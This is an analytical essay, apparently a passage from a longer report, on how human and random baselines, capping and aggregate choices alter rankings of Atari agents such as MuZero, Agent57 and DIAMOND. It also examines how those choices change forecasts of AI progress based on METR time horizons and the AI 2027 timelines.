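| Capped mean | 89.9% | 100% | Agent57 |
| Games above the tester | 51 | 57 | Agent57 |

MuZero fell short of the tester in six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. These games account for all of the 10.1 points by which its capped mean falls short of 100%. The IQM leaves them out because all six are in MuZero's lowest quarter. If MuZero had equaled the tester in all six, its uncapped mean would have risen by only 12 points, from 5,662% to 5,674%.

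A single high score has a much larger effect. MuZero's 896-point lead over Agent57 in the mean combines large gains and losses in individual games that partly cancel out. MuZero scored 27,469% at Beam Rider and Agent57 scored about 1,812%, which adds 450 percentage points to the lead when averaged over 57 games. James Bond reduces the lead by 607 points, because Agent57 scored about 49,600% there and MuZero about 15,000%.

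A different human baseline in one game could therefore have changed which agent had the higher mean. In James Bond, the human tester scored 303 points and random play scored 29. If the tester had scored less than about 140, the smaller gap between the human and random scores would have increased Agent57's normalized advantage in that game enough to give it the higher mean.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also use an unusual random baseline for Video Pinball. They list a random score of 0, where the usual reference is 16,257, and their published means are based on that 0. With the usual reference, MuZero's mean would be 6,765% and Agent57's 5,881%, both about 1,100 percentage points higher than published. MuZero would still lead by almost the same margin. The capped means would not change, because both agents score far above the human tester in this game with either baseline.

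The medians are less sensitive to extreme scores, but they can jump. MuZero's median of 2,382% is its score at Seaquest. Aitchison and colleagues list a median of 2,041% for MuZero, which is its score at River Raid, the next game below Seaquest, so the median seems to have moved by just one place in MuZero's ranked scores. They list a median of 1,975% for Agent57, which reduces MuZero's lead from 448 points to 66.

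Aitchison and colleagues also use a transformation that keeps high scores from dominating. With z as a percentage and negative scores counted as 0, they calculate

y = log10(1 + z)

An increase from 10% to 100% then counts about as much as one from 1,000% to 10,000%. Averaging each agent's transformed scores and converting the result back to a percentage gives about 1,630% for Agent57 and 1,110% for MuZero, so Agent57 leads without any cap. For scores well above 1%, halving a game's span adds about 0.3 to both agents' values of y, so the human baseline almost cancels out of the comparison, as it does with a geometric mean.

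### Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV2

Using the world records instead of the tester as the human baseline also reversed the order of Rainbow and IQN, the agent from Dabney's paper. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and compared it with several agents, including these two.

| Summary over 55 games | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV2 |
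|---|---|---|---|
| Median, tester = 100% | 147% | 129% | 215% |
| Mean, tester = 100% | 912% | 885% | 1,133% |
| Mean, record = 100% | 17% | 21% | 44% |
| Mean, record = 100%, each game capped at 100% | 17% | 21% | 28% |

Rainbow leads IQN on both measures that use the tester but trails it on both that use records. The paper's text slightly misstates this, crediting Rainbow with a lead on only the first measure.

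Two games explain most of the reversal in the means. At Video Pinball, Rainbow scored 466,895 and IQN scored 415,833. The tester beat random play by only 1,411 points in this game, so on the tester's scale the gap between the two systems adds 66 percentage points to Rainbow's lead in the mean. That lead is only 27 percentage points in total, so IQN would have the higher mean without this game. On the record scale, the gap adds almost nothing to Rainbow's mean, because the record beats random play by 89 million points.

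Skiing then provides about 60% of IQN's lead over Rainbow in the record mean. IQN scored −11,162 in the game, while Rainbow scored −28,708, far worse than random play. Skiing added a similar number of points to IQN's lead on the tester's scale, but that was tiny compared with the contribution from Video Pinball. IQN's lead against the records is therefore weaker evidence of general skill than it seems.

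The medians come from different games. Rainbow's median of 147% is its score on Amidar, and IQN's median of 129% is its score on Chopper Command. Hafner and colleagues object to the median because an agent could score zero on almost half of the games without lowering it. Researchers who care about the median would have little reason to spend computing time on those games.

Even on the median, the order of IQN and Rainbow is not stable. In the published results that Aitchison and colleagues collected, IQN has a median of 237% and Rainbow 227%. Using results from up to 62 algorithms, they looked for five games that could replace the full set and chose Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. A weighted sum of the log scores in these games usually predicts the full median to within about 10%. For IQN and Rainbow it predicts 215% and 225%, which reverses their order. An error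 of 10% is small compared with the difference between Rainbow and MuZero, but larger than the gap between many competing agents.

Hafner and colleagues recommend the capped record mean because no small group of games can dominate it. For DreamerV2, the cap reduces the mean from 44% to 28%, almost entirely because of Up N Down and Assault, where the agent far exceeded the records. The cap also reduces DreamerV2's relative lead over IQN from about 110% to 33%.

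The choice of aggregate can also change whether part of an agent seems essential or unnecessary. Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV2 one at a time and measured the effect. When they removed layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a neural network in a stable range, the mean on the tester's scale fell from 1,133% to 595%, but the capped record mean stayed at 25%.

However, the 1,133% mean may be a copying error. It appears both for the earlier version of DreamerV2 used in these tests and for the later version in the main comparison, although the other three aggregates differ between the versions. The main comparison has a smaller example without this problem. When Hafner and colleagues changed two training settings gradually instead of keeping them fixed, the median rose from 215% to 264%, the mean fell from 1,133% to 1,045%, and the capped record mean remained at 28%.

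### Interquartile means and performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean, which a few games can dominate, and the median, which ignores most of the scores. They count each training run on each game as a separate score, so five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, and the IQM averages roughly the middle 65.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested how reliable the median is by running five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of play per game. The paper estimates that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs per game for a reasonably precise median, far more than most can run. Detecting an artificial 25% increase in one algorithm's scores took about 25 runs with the median, and detecting a 10% increase took 100. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed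 fewer runs in both cases.

A median from a few runs can also be wrong on average. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 3 percentage points between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average advantage of 8 points over a competitor.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest publishing a performance profile, a curve that shows what share of the runs scored above each possible threshold. For M tasks with N runs each, the height of the curve at threshold t is

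F(t) = (number of runs with z > t) / (M × N)

The median is the threshold at which the curve falls to 50%. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the whole curve, and the optimality gap is the area between the curve and the 100% line, up to a threshold of 100%. If one agent's curve is never below another's, all of these aggregates give the same order, apart from possible ties. If the curves cross, the order can depend on the aggregate.

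The curves of Rainbow and IQN cross, so neither agent is better across the whole range. At most thresholds below about 200%, Rainbow has more runs scoring above the threshold, while IQN has more at higher thresholds. This fits Rainbow's higher median, since both medians are below 200%.

An error in one game's baselines can move that game's runs past a threshold, but those runs make up only 1/M of the total, so with 55 games the height of the profile curve changes by at most 1.8 percentage points. Replacing the tester's scores with records changes the baselines of all the games at once, so it can change the whole curve.

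Another measure from the same paper, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on the same task, averaged over all tasks. It needs no baselines, because normalizing doesn't change which of two raw scores is higher as long as the span is positive. On Procgen, the suite of 16 games, the algorithm UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, although its developers had reported that it improved on PLR. Like performance percentiles, the measure doesn't show how large an improvement is.

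Procgen also shows why the upper baseline matters before anyone chooses how to combine the scores. Dividing scores by PPO's gives the most weight to games where PPO does badly, so it can produce a different ranking from normalizing by each game's minimum and maximum scores, which Agarwal and colleagues prefer. Suppose scores in two games range from 0 to 10, and PPO scores 1 in the first and 8 in the second. If algorithm A scores 2 and 8 and algorithm B scores 1 and 10, A has the higher mean when scores are divided by PPO's (1.5 to 1.125), but B has the higher mean when they are normalized by the minimum and maximum (0.55 to 0.5).

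| Upper baseline | A's mean | B's mean | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's score | 150% | 112.5% | A |
| Maximum score | 50% | 55% | B |

A's one extra point in the first game gives it twice PPO's score, while B's two extra points in the second give it only 25% more than PPO. Using the IQM would not remove this difference in weights. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, doesn't have this problem because every task has a maximum of 1,000 points, so dividing by the maximum keeps the weights equal.

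Agarwal and colleagues found that algorithms ranked differently on the full Atari benchmark depending on whether they used the median, the IQM or the optimality gap. Newer algorithms tended to have higher medians and IQMs, but seemed to do worse in games where they were below human level. They leave open which aggregate is best, since it often depends on how the scores are distributed.

### The two halves of Atari 100k

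*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness in agents that learn a model of the game and practise inside it. DIAMOND, which predicts future screens with the kind of model used in image generators, had the highest mean HNS (146%) of the six agents compared on Atari 100k. But it was the worst of the six on the half of the games where earlier agents do badly compared with the tester.

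Lim and colleagues split the 26 games in half by the average HNS of four earlier agents (TWM, IRIS, DreamerV3 and STORM). Thirteen games, including Boxing and Krull, averaged at least about 75%, and the other thirteen, including Seaquest and Private Eye, averaged less. DIAMOND's mean HNS was 279% on the higher-scoring half and 12.7% on the lower-scoring half. Lim and colleagues report this as a 21-fold gap, although their rounded means give 22.

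Lim and colleagues combine the two halves with a harmonic mean. If a and b are an agent's mean HNS on each half, its score is

2ab / (a + b)

An agent that averages 100% on both halves of the games scores 100%, while one that averages 190% on one half and 10% on the other scores 19%, although its ordinary mean is also 100%. Lim and colleagues average within each half before taking the harmonic mean because a harmonic mean over all 26 games, like a geometric mean, would fail for agents with zero or negative scores.

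The harmonic means in the next table are calculated from the published means for each half. A lower optimality gap is better. JEDI is Lim and colleagues' own agent, a variant of DIAMOND that predicts compressed descriptions of the screen instead of the screen itself.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap | Harmonic mean of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWM | 96% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 30% |
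| IRIS | 105% | 28.9% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 30% |
| DreamerV3 | 113% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 35% |
| STORM | 122% | 42.5% | 56.1% | 47.2% | 43% |
| DIAMOND | 146% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 48.0% | 24% |
| JEDI | 136% | 36.1% | 60.9% | 48.0% | 53% |

Four different agents rank first in at least one column. TWM has the lowest mean and the highest median, and DIAMOND ranks first by mean and last by harmonic mean.

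Lim and colleagues criticize the IQM for removing whole games. It drops the top and bottom quarters of runs to exclude unusual ones, but nearly all runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull are in the top quarter, and nearly all runs of Private Eye and Seaquest are in the bottom. A researcher could therefore make real progress in Seaquest without changing the IQM. They also object that the optimality gap gives no credit for progress beyond human level.

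Their own score, the harmonic mean, has a similar problem because the stronger half barely affects it when an agent is as uneven as DIAMOND. At that agent's scores, an extra 10 percentage points on the weaker half would raise the harmonic mean by about 18 points, while the same gain on the stronger half would raise it by 0.04 points. For small gains, the weaker half counts (a / b)² times as much as the stronger half, where a is the stronger half's score and b is the weaker half's. This ratio is about 480 for DIAMOND. The plain mean weights both halves equally, but high scores dominate it.

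A more basic objection is that Lim and colleagues split the games into halves using the results of four of the agents they compare. Those four were bound to do worse on the second half, and similar agents were likely to. Sorting the games by the results of an agent outside the comparison would test this objection. The paper also lists scores for an older agent, SimPLe, whose 13 best games match the first half except that Ms. Pacman replaces Kangaroo.

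This small change lifts DIAMOND from last to fourth of six on the weaker half and cuts its gap between the halves from 22-fold to 11-fold. It also puts STORM ahead of JEDI on the harmonic mean, 55% to 54%. With the original halves, leaving out Bank Heist alone would lift DIAMOND out of last place on the weaker half, ahead of TWM. The imbalance is real, but its size and the order of the agents depend on which half one or two games are assigned to.

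The tester's scores are not the main cause of the gap either. With the records listed by Hafner and colleagues as the upper baseline instead, DIAMOND's mean is about 28% on one of the original halves and 0.2% on the other, a gap of more than 140-fold. Most of the 28% comes from Boxing, Pong and Freeway, where the maximum score is low and DIAMOND nearly reaches it.

Lim and colleagues also looked for differences between the games. Seven games in the weaker half involve shooting at enemies, compared with two in the stronger half, and games in the weaker half have more joystick actions on average. These differences make it more plausible that the split reflects something about the games. But the researchers found them after dividing the games, and with only 26 games some differences would appear by chance.

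### What capping fixes and what it hides

A cap keeps an agent from making up for failures in some games with enormous scores in others. It also makes some baseline errors harmless, such as the one in the random score for Video Pinball. But an error in the human baseline still affects the result in games where the agent is below human level.

Capping achieves this by ignoring differences above the cap. In 51 of the 57 games, both MuZero and Agent57 beat the tester, so if scores are capped at the tester's level (100%), their means differ only because of the other six. Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games, so its capped mean can't rise any further. A later agent that also beat the tester in every game would tie with it, even with scores ten times as high.

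Agents can still improve substantially after they beat the human tester. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also improved an older agent, R2D2. The new version had a mean of 5,462% and a median of 2,358%, both higher than Agent57's, but its capped mean was 96.9% because it scored below the tester in three games. The capped mean is useful to someone who wants an agent without serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show which agent is better in a typical game.

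Raising the cap to the world record restores most of this information, because agents exceed far fewer records than tester scores. With Hafner and colleagues' records on 55 games, and negative scores counted as 0, Agent57 has a capped mean of 56.9% and MuZero 56.1%. Agent57's clear lead under the tester cap almost disappears. Counting MuZero's below-random results in Skiing and Solaris in full would lower its capped mean to 54.4%, a larger change than the gap between the two agents.

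The result also depends on whether researchers cap scores before or after averaging an agent's training runs. If two runs score 50% and 150%, capping their average gives 100%, while capping each run first gives 75%. Hafner and colleagues specify that any aggregate must be calculated before averaging over runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged Agent57's six runs on each game. In Skiing, the average was 134 points better than the tester's score, with a reported spread of 608 points, so at least one run probably scored worse than the tester. If so, capping each run separately would have put Agent57's capped mean below 100%.

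## Reading rates of progress and making forecasts

People also use normalized scores to judge how fast AI is improving and when it will reach human level. On a four-option test, a model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 40% gives a third more correct answers, but its margin above the 25% chance rate triples, from 5 points to 15.

A growth rate is a ratio of two scores, so it depends on the lower baseline r and not on the human score h. The gap that remains below the upper baseline behaves the other way round. For two results s1 and s2 on the same task,

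(1 − z2) / (1 − z1) = (h − s2) / (h − s1)

Here r cancels out, but h still matters. The table shows a system that gains 10 points a year on a four-option test, with a perfect score as the upper baseline.

| Year | Raw accuracy | Growth in raw accuracy | Growth in chance-corrected accuracy | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | | |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 200% | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 17% |
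| 4 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 70% | 17% | 29% | 25% |

Progress slows slightly in the third column, slows sharply in the fourth and speeds up in the last. A claim that AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on whether someone counts correct answers, correct answers above chance or incorrect answers.

Clipping and capping can change the shape of a trend even more. Suppose the best model on a four-option test starts at 13%, because many of its early answers are unreadable, and gains 4 points every year. The human score is 35%, about what untrained crowdworkers got on MMLU.

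| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 13% | 17% | 21% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| Normalized score | −120% | −80% | −40% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 120% | 160% |
| Clipped at 0%, capped at 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The last row looks like three years without progress, a sudden rise and then a halt. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes similar patterns in vision and language benchmarks: continuous growth, saturation, and stagnation followed by a burst. Real progress can follow any of these patterns, but clipping and capping can also make a straight line look like either of the last two.

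### The chart of AI against human performance

One widely reproduced chart gives every benchmark its own lower baseline. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, used it to show that AI once took decades to pass human performance on a benchmark and now often takes only a few years. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, which updates the chart, gives the formula

y = (X − H) / |S − H|

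X is a system's result, H is the human score, and S is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. S is therefore scaled to −1 and H to 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) republishes the updated data for 12 benchmarks, with S scaled to −100 instead.

If S is below H, y equals the usual normalized score, calculated with S as the lower baseline, minus 1. The starting level is therefore AI performance when the benchmark came out, which may be far above chance. The next table shows how much this matters when the human score is 90 and the best system gains 5 points a year.

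| First result | Distance to human level | A 5-point gain on the chart | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 points | 50 units | 2 |
| 60 | 30 points | 17 units | 6 |
| 20 | 70 points | 7 units | 14 |

Every curve that reaches human level has climbed the same 100 units, so its average slope is 100 divided by the number of years it took. A benchmark that starts close to human level has a steep curve even if AI improves at an ordinary pace.

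Scores on SuperGLUE and MMLU show this. On SuperGLUE, the best system was almost 20 points below humans in 2019, and models led the ranking by early 2021. That is roughly 10 points a year, or 50 units a year on the chart. On MMLU, the best system in the original paper scored 48.9% in 2020, 41 points below estimated expert accuracy, and models closed the gap in about four years. That is also roughly 10 points a year, but only 25 units a year on the chart. The SuperGLUE curve is twice as steep because its starting gap was half as large.

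Contextual AI notes that the curves of newer language benchmarks are slightly less steep and attributes this to harder tests and to models that see few or no examples before answering. The comparison with MMLU suggests that part of the difference comes from how far the first result was below human performance.

Starting gaps can't explain the whole change from decades to years, however. Suppose an old benchmark took 20 years to reach human level and a new one took two, which makes the new normalized curve ten times as steep. If the new benchmark started 20 points below humans, the old one would have had to start 200 points below them for the raw pace to be equal. The largest gap on a scale from 0 to 100 is 100 points, so starting gaps could account for a factor of five at most, and the raw pace must have at least doubled.

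That is a lower limit on the change in points per year, and points are an imperfect measure of difficulty. A system that goes from 99.0% to 99.5% halves its errors but gains only half a point. Slow progress on an old test with already high scores may therefore hide large improvements.

A weak first result can also make later progress look fast. Suppose the first result on a benchmark is 60, from a simple system, when an existing system would have scored 75. If the human score is 90, running the existing system later raises the curve by 50 units, even though that system isn't new.

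The choice of human score can even change the sign of a curve's starting point. If H for MMLU were the 34.5% scored by crowdworkers instead of the 89.8% estimated for experts, the first result would be above H. The absolute value in the formula would then put that result at +100 instead of −100. The late-2024 models would be at about +385, and the chart would not show AI crossing the human level.

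Our World in Data also replaces the benchmarks' names with broader labels. BIG-Bench Hard becomes "Complex reasoning", HellaSwag becomes "Predictive reasoning" and SuperGLUE becomes "Nuanced language interpretation". A curve crosses zero when a system beats the score of one group of people on one dataset, but a reader who sees only the label may think that AI has passed people at reasoning in general. The data end in 2023, so the chart leaves out the large gains since then.

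### The AI Index chart

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a similar chart without a lower baseline. For each benchmark and year, it divides the best model's score by the human score, so 105% means the model's score was 5% higher than the human score.

Leaving out the lower baseline is the same as setting it to 0. That is reasonable for OSWorld, where an agent rarely completes a computer task by luck, but not for multiple-choice tests. The AI Index uses a human score of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, so someone who guesses and gets 25% of the answers right scores 25 / 81.2, or 31% of human level. The best accuracy in 2025, 93%, is 115% of human level on this scale and 121% after correcting for chance.

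The two charts describe the same progress on MMLU very differently.

| Scale | Best result in 2020 (48.9%) | Late 2024 (about 90%) | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result = −100, experts = 0 | −100 | 0 | 25 |
| No lower baseline, experts = 100% | 54% | 100% | 11 |
| Chance = 0%, experts = 100% | 37% | 100% | 16 |

Depending on the scale, AI in 2020 was at the very beginning, more than halfway, or a little over a third of the way to the expert score. On all three scales, AI reaches human level in late 2024, because the crossing date depends only on the human baseline h and the raw scores.

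The AI Index chart marks human level with a single line, but the people it represents differ from test to test. For GPQA, they are the experts who checked the questions. For MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the reference is the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. For OSWorld, it is the students' score of 72%. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the highest possible value relative to the human baseline also differs. A perfect system would get 123% on GPQA, 113% on MMMU and 138% on OSWorld, so a curve that flattens at 113% on MMMU may do so only because no higher score is possible.

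In the report's text, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rise from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Later in the same chapter, the best model as of February 2026 solves only about 76.8% of the problems. If the chart used similar results, the human baseline would be a little under 80% of problems solved, and the 2024 score would correspond to roughly 47%.

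The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated the figures as a jump in performance "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Readers could easily conclude that AI had solved almost the whole benchmark. The relative growth is about two-thirds on both the raw and human-normalized scales, because the human score cancels out of the ratio. But nearly a quarter of the problems remain unsolved on the raw scale, even though the normalized score leaves almost no room for improvement.

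### How the human score moves a forecast date

Forecasters often extend a trend until it crosses human level. Accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever, so many of them work with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. At 50%, the log-odds are 0. If they rise by g per year from a current success rate of s, the system reaches the human score h after

(log-odds of h − log-odds of s) / g years

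The table uses s = 50% and g = 1.

| Human score | Years until AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 65% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.8 |
| 81% | 1.45 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 98% | 3.9 |
| 100% | Never |

Published expert scores for GPQA include 65%, just under 70% and 81%, although the 65% comes from a larger set of questions. Using the highest instead of the lowest moves this forecast by ten months. As the last row shows, a log-odds trend can't give a date for reaching a reference such as the 100% for ARC-AGI-2, because it approaches 100% but never reaches it.

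Sampling error in the human score matters more when that score is high. If the human score is h and the log-odds of the model's score grow by g per year, an error of e in the human score moves the forecast date of human parity by about e / (h × (1 − h) × g) years. When g is 1, an error of 3 points moves the date by about seven weeks if the human score is 65%, and by four months if it is 90%.

The faster scores rise, the less the choice of human baseline affects the date when models pass it. OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on GPQA Diamond in 2024, passing the two lower expert scores. By the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7%, the first result above the highest expert score of 81.2%. The choice of experts therefore changed the crossing date by only a few months.

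The random baseline can also change the forecast date for reaching the human baseline, although it doesn't affect the raw score needed to reach it. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test rose from 35% to 50% over the past year. A forecaster can extend the trend in either raw or chance-corrected accuracy, using either a straight line or log-odds.

| Method | Years to 65% | Years to 81% |
|---|---|---|
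| Straight line, raw or corrected | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Log-odds of raw accuracy | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Log-odds of corrected accuracy | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Correcting for chance only shifts and stretches the scale, so a straight line fitted to the scores reaches the human score on the same date with or without the correction. A trend fitted in log-odds does change. The rise from last year's 35% to 50% becomes a rise from 13% to 33%, which is much larger in log-odds, so the corrected scores show faster past progress and give an earlier date for reaching the human score.

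### Timing errors and the growth of time horizons

METR's time horizons have no upper limit, so forecasters can extend them without choosing a human accuracy. But they depend on how long people took. Because METR's curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, its prediction for an agent with a 50% horizon of H on a task with a human time of t depends on

log2 H − log2 t

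If every human time is k times as long as it should be, each log2 t rises by log2 k and the horizon becomes k × H.

If horizons double every D days, an agent whose horizon is H now reaches a threshold T after D × log2(T / H) days. Replacing H with k × H gives

D × log2(T / (k × H)) = D × log2(T / H) − D × log2 k

The forecast date moves forward by log2 k doublings, and D doesn't change. An error by a factor of 2 shifts the date by one doubling and an error by a factor of 4 shifts it by two, however far away the threshold is. This assumes the threshold is a fixed number of hours. If the threshold is a particular task that the same people timed, the measured time contains the same error and the date doesn't move.

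The next table applies the formula to the human-time corrections from the section on agents. It uses METR's two doubling times from January 2026, about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

| Change in the human times | Factor | Doublings | Shift at 131 days | Shift at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including failed attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 months earlier | 2.3 to 3.6 months earlier |
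| An error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months either way | 8 months either way |
| Maintainers instead of contractors | 1/5 to 1/18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 10 to 18 months later | 15 to 27 months later |

The choice between a newcomer and an experienced employee as the human baseline therefore matters much more than how METR treats failures. Forecasts of when AI can do a month of work may differ by more than a year depending on which worker is used, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

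The doubling time does change if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose that

measured time = c × (true time)^a

The logarithm of the measured horizon grows a times as fast as that of the true horizon, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by a. If a = 1.1, people's times are overestimated by a further 26% for every tenfold increase in task length, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of 144 days. If a = 0.9, long tasks look too short, and the same measurement would mean a true doubling time of 118 days.

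This is why ErnestScribbler asks METR for data on who attempted which tasks. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, *a* would be below 1, and AI would be improving faster than the published trend. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%.

An error that affects only the estimated times of tasks above a certain length can distort the recent trend most of all. Suppose that horizons really double every 196 days, or 1.9 times a year, and that the estimated times of all tasks over eight hours are double the true times. In the year when the best models move into that range, their measured horizons gain an extra doubling, so the apparent doubling time falls to 128 days. It returns to 196 days once all new models are in that range.

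### What METR's revisions changed

The January revision shows that changing the tasks can change the estimated growth rate. When METR compared the old and new task sets, the long-run trend was almost the same, but the trend since 2023 was considerably steeper with the new set.

| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period, old tasks | 195.8 days | 3.6 times |
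| Whole period, new tasks | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165.3 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |

The new estimate for the period since 2023 lies just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR changed the tasks and some of the human times at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. *METR time horizons now 10x year* starts the trend in 2024 and gets growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. The starting year therefore affects the doubling time more than any of ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times, each of which changed it by less than 10%.

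According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by 10–15%. At 131 days per doubling, that equals three or four weeks of progress. The estimated times of very long tasks therefore had a modest effect when the analysis appeared in March, but the effect should grow as models succeed at more of those tasks.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a similar rate on another benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long people would need. Horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026, compared with METR's figures for roughly the same period of 5.4 months with the old tasks and 4.3 with the new ones. The agreement makes it less likely that the times from METR's contractors caused the trend, but it doesn't rule out an error that both sets of times share, such as overestimating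 the longest tasks.

Forecasts based on these trends have quickly become outdated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5, which had about five. The author doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few tasks of that length and their human completion times are more often guesses. If those guesses were a little more than double the true times, the error could account for the whole jump.

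A forecast date can change much less than the horizon it is based on. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, assuming stronger people on the longest tasks cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 35.9 minutes but moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. The AI and human success curves are nearly parallel, so a moderate further improvement in the AI is enough to lift its whole curve above the human one.

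The human times for the very long tasks in METR's November update are also estimates. Errors in them would mainly affect the results of the newest models, where forecasters look for acceleration in the trend.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The timelines model behind it used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extrapolated METR's time horizons. The second estimated when AI would reach a high human-relative score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, then added time for the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real software work.

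The date of saturation depends on whether the threshold is the average expert's score, the reference solution's score of 1, or the best expert's score. Suppose the best expert scores 1.5, and AI averages 0.6 and gains 0.4 a year. AI would match the reference solution after one year and the best expert after two and a quarter. The date also depends on the time budget, which determined whether the agents of 2024 or the experts scored higher.

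Because the model adds the gaps to the saturation date, moving that date by 15 months moves the final forecast by 15 months. But RE-Bench supplies only the saturation date, and if the gaps take anywhere from one year to six, the choice between human scores accounts for a small part of the total uncertainty.

Much of the criticism concerned other parts of the model. One critic noted that a revised version gave dates years later than the published story. The forecasters agreed that its median dates were 2029 and 2030, but replied that it still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Another commenter defended the allowance for the difference between clean benchmark tasks and ordinary work, but conceded that it might be too small.

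The horizon method also raised the question of whether growth would stay exponential. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's authors, one topic is when time horizons become infinite. A horizon can become infinite on a definite date if each doubling takes less time than the last. If the next doubling takes D days and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

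D + 0.9 × D + 0.81 × D + ... = 10 × D

With D = 131 days, that is about 3.6 years. Today's horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so a constant error in the human times doesn't change the date. An error in D or in the 10% can change it a great deal.

The AI Futures Project later replaced the RE-Bench method. It explained in August 2026 that its next model used METR's coding horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Effective compute is a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms, and an Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast therefore still used human working time to measure how capable such a system has to be.

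In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a simple trend that doubles every 131 days, a constant error in human times would have to exceed a factor of ten to move a date that far. New evidence and changes to the model can therefore shift a forecast more than most disputes about how METR times people would.

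The largest revision followed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone seems harder to reach than the Automated Coder, because a company must prefer the AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

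Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Their main evidence is an estimate from METR rather than a score relative to humans. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 1.7 figure matches 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end.

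This estimate avoids both random and human scores, but it still uses the company's earlier pace as a baseline, and the choice of comparison period can change the result. In METR's public horizons, a doubling time of 131 days is 1.5 times as fast as one of 196 days, so progress since 2023 looks either normal or 50% faster, depending on the period used. Even so, remeasuring the experts on RE-Bench would not invalidate the 2027 forecast.

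Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tasks themselves are unrepresentative. He compares horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark results. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario exceed the internal figures by 111 and 114 times, respectively.

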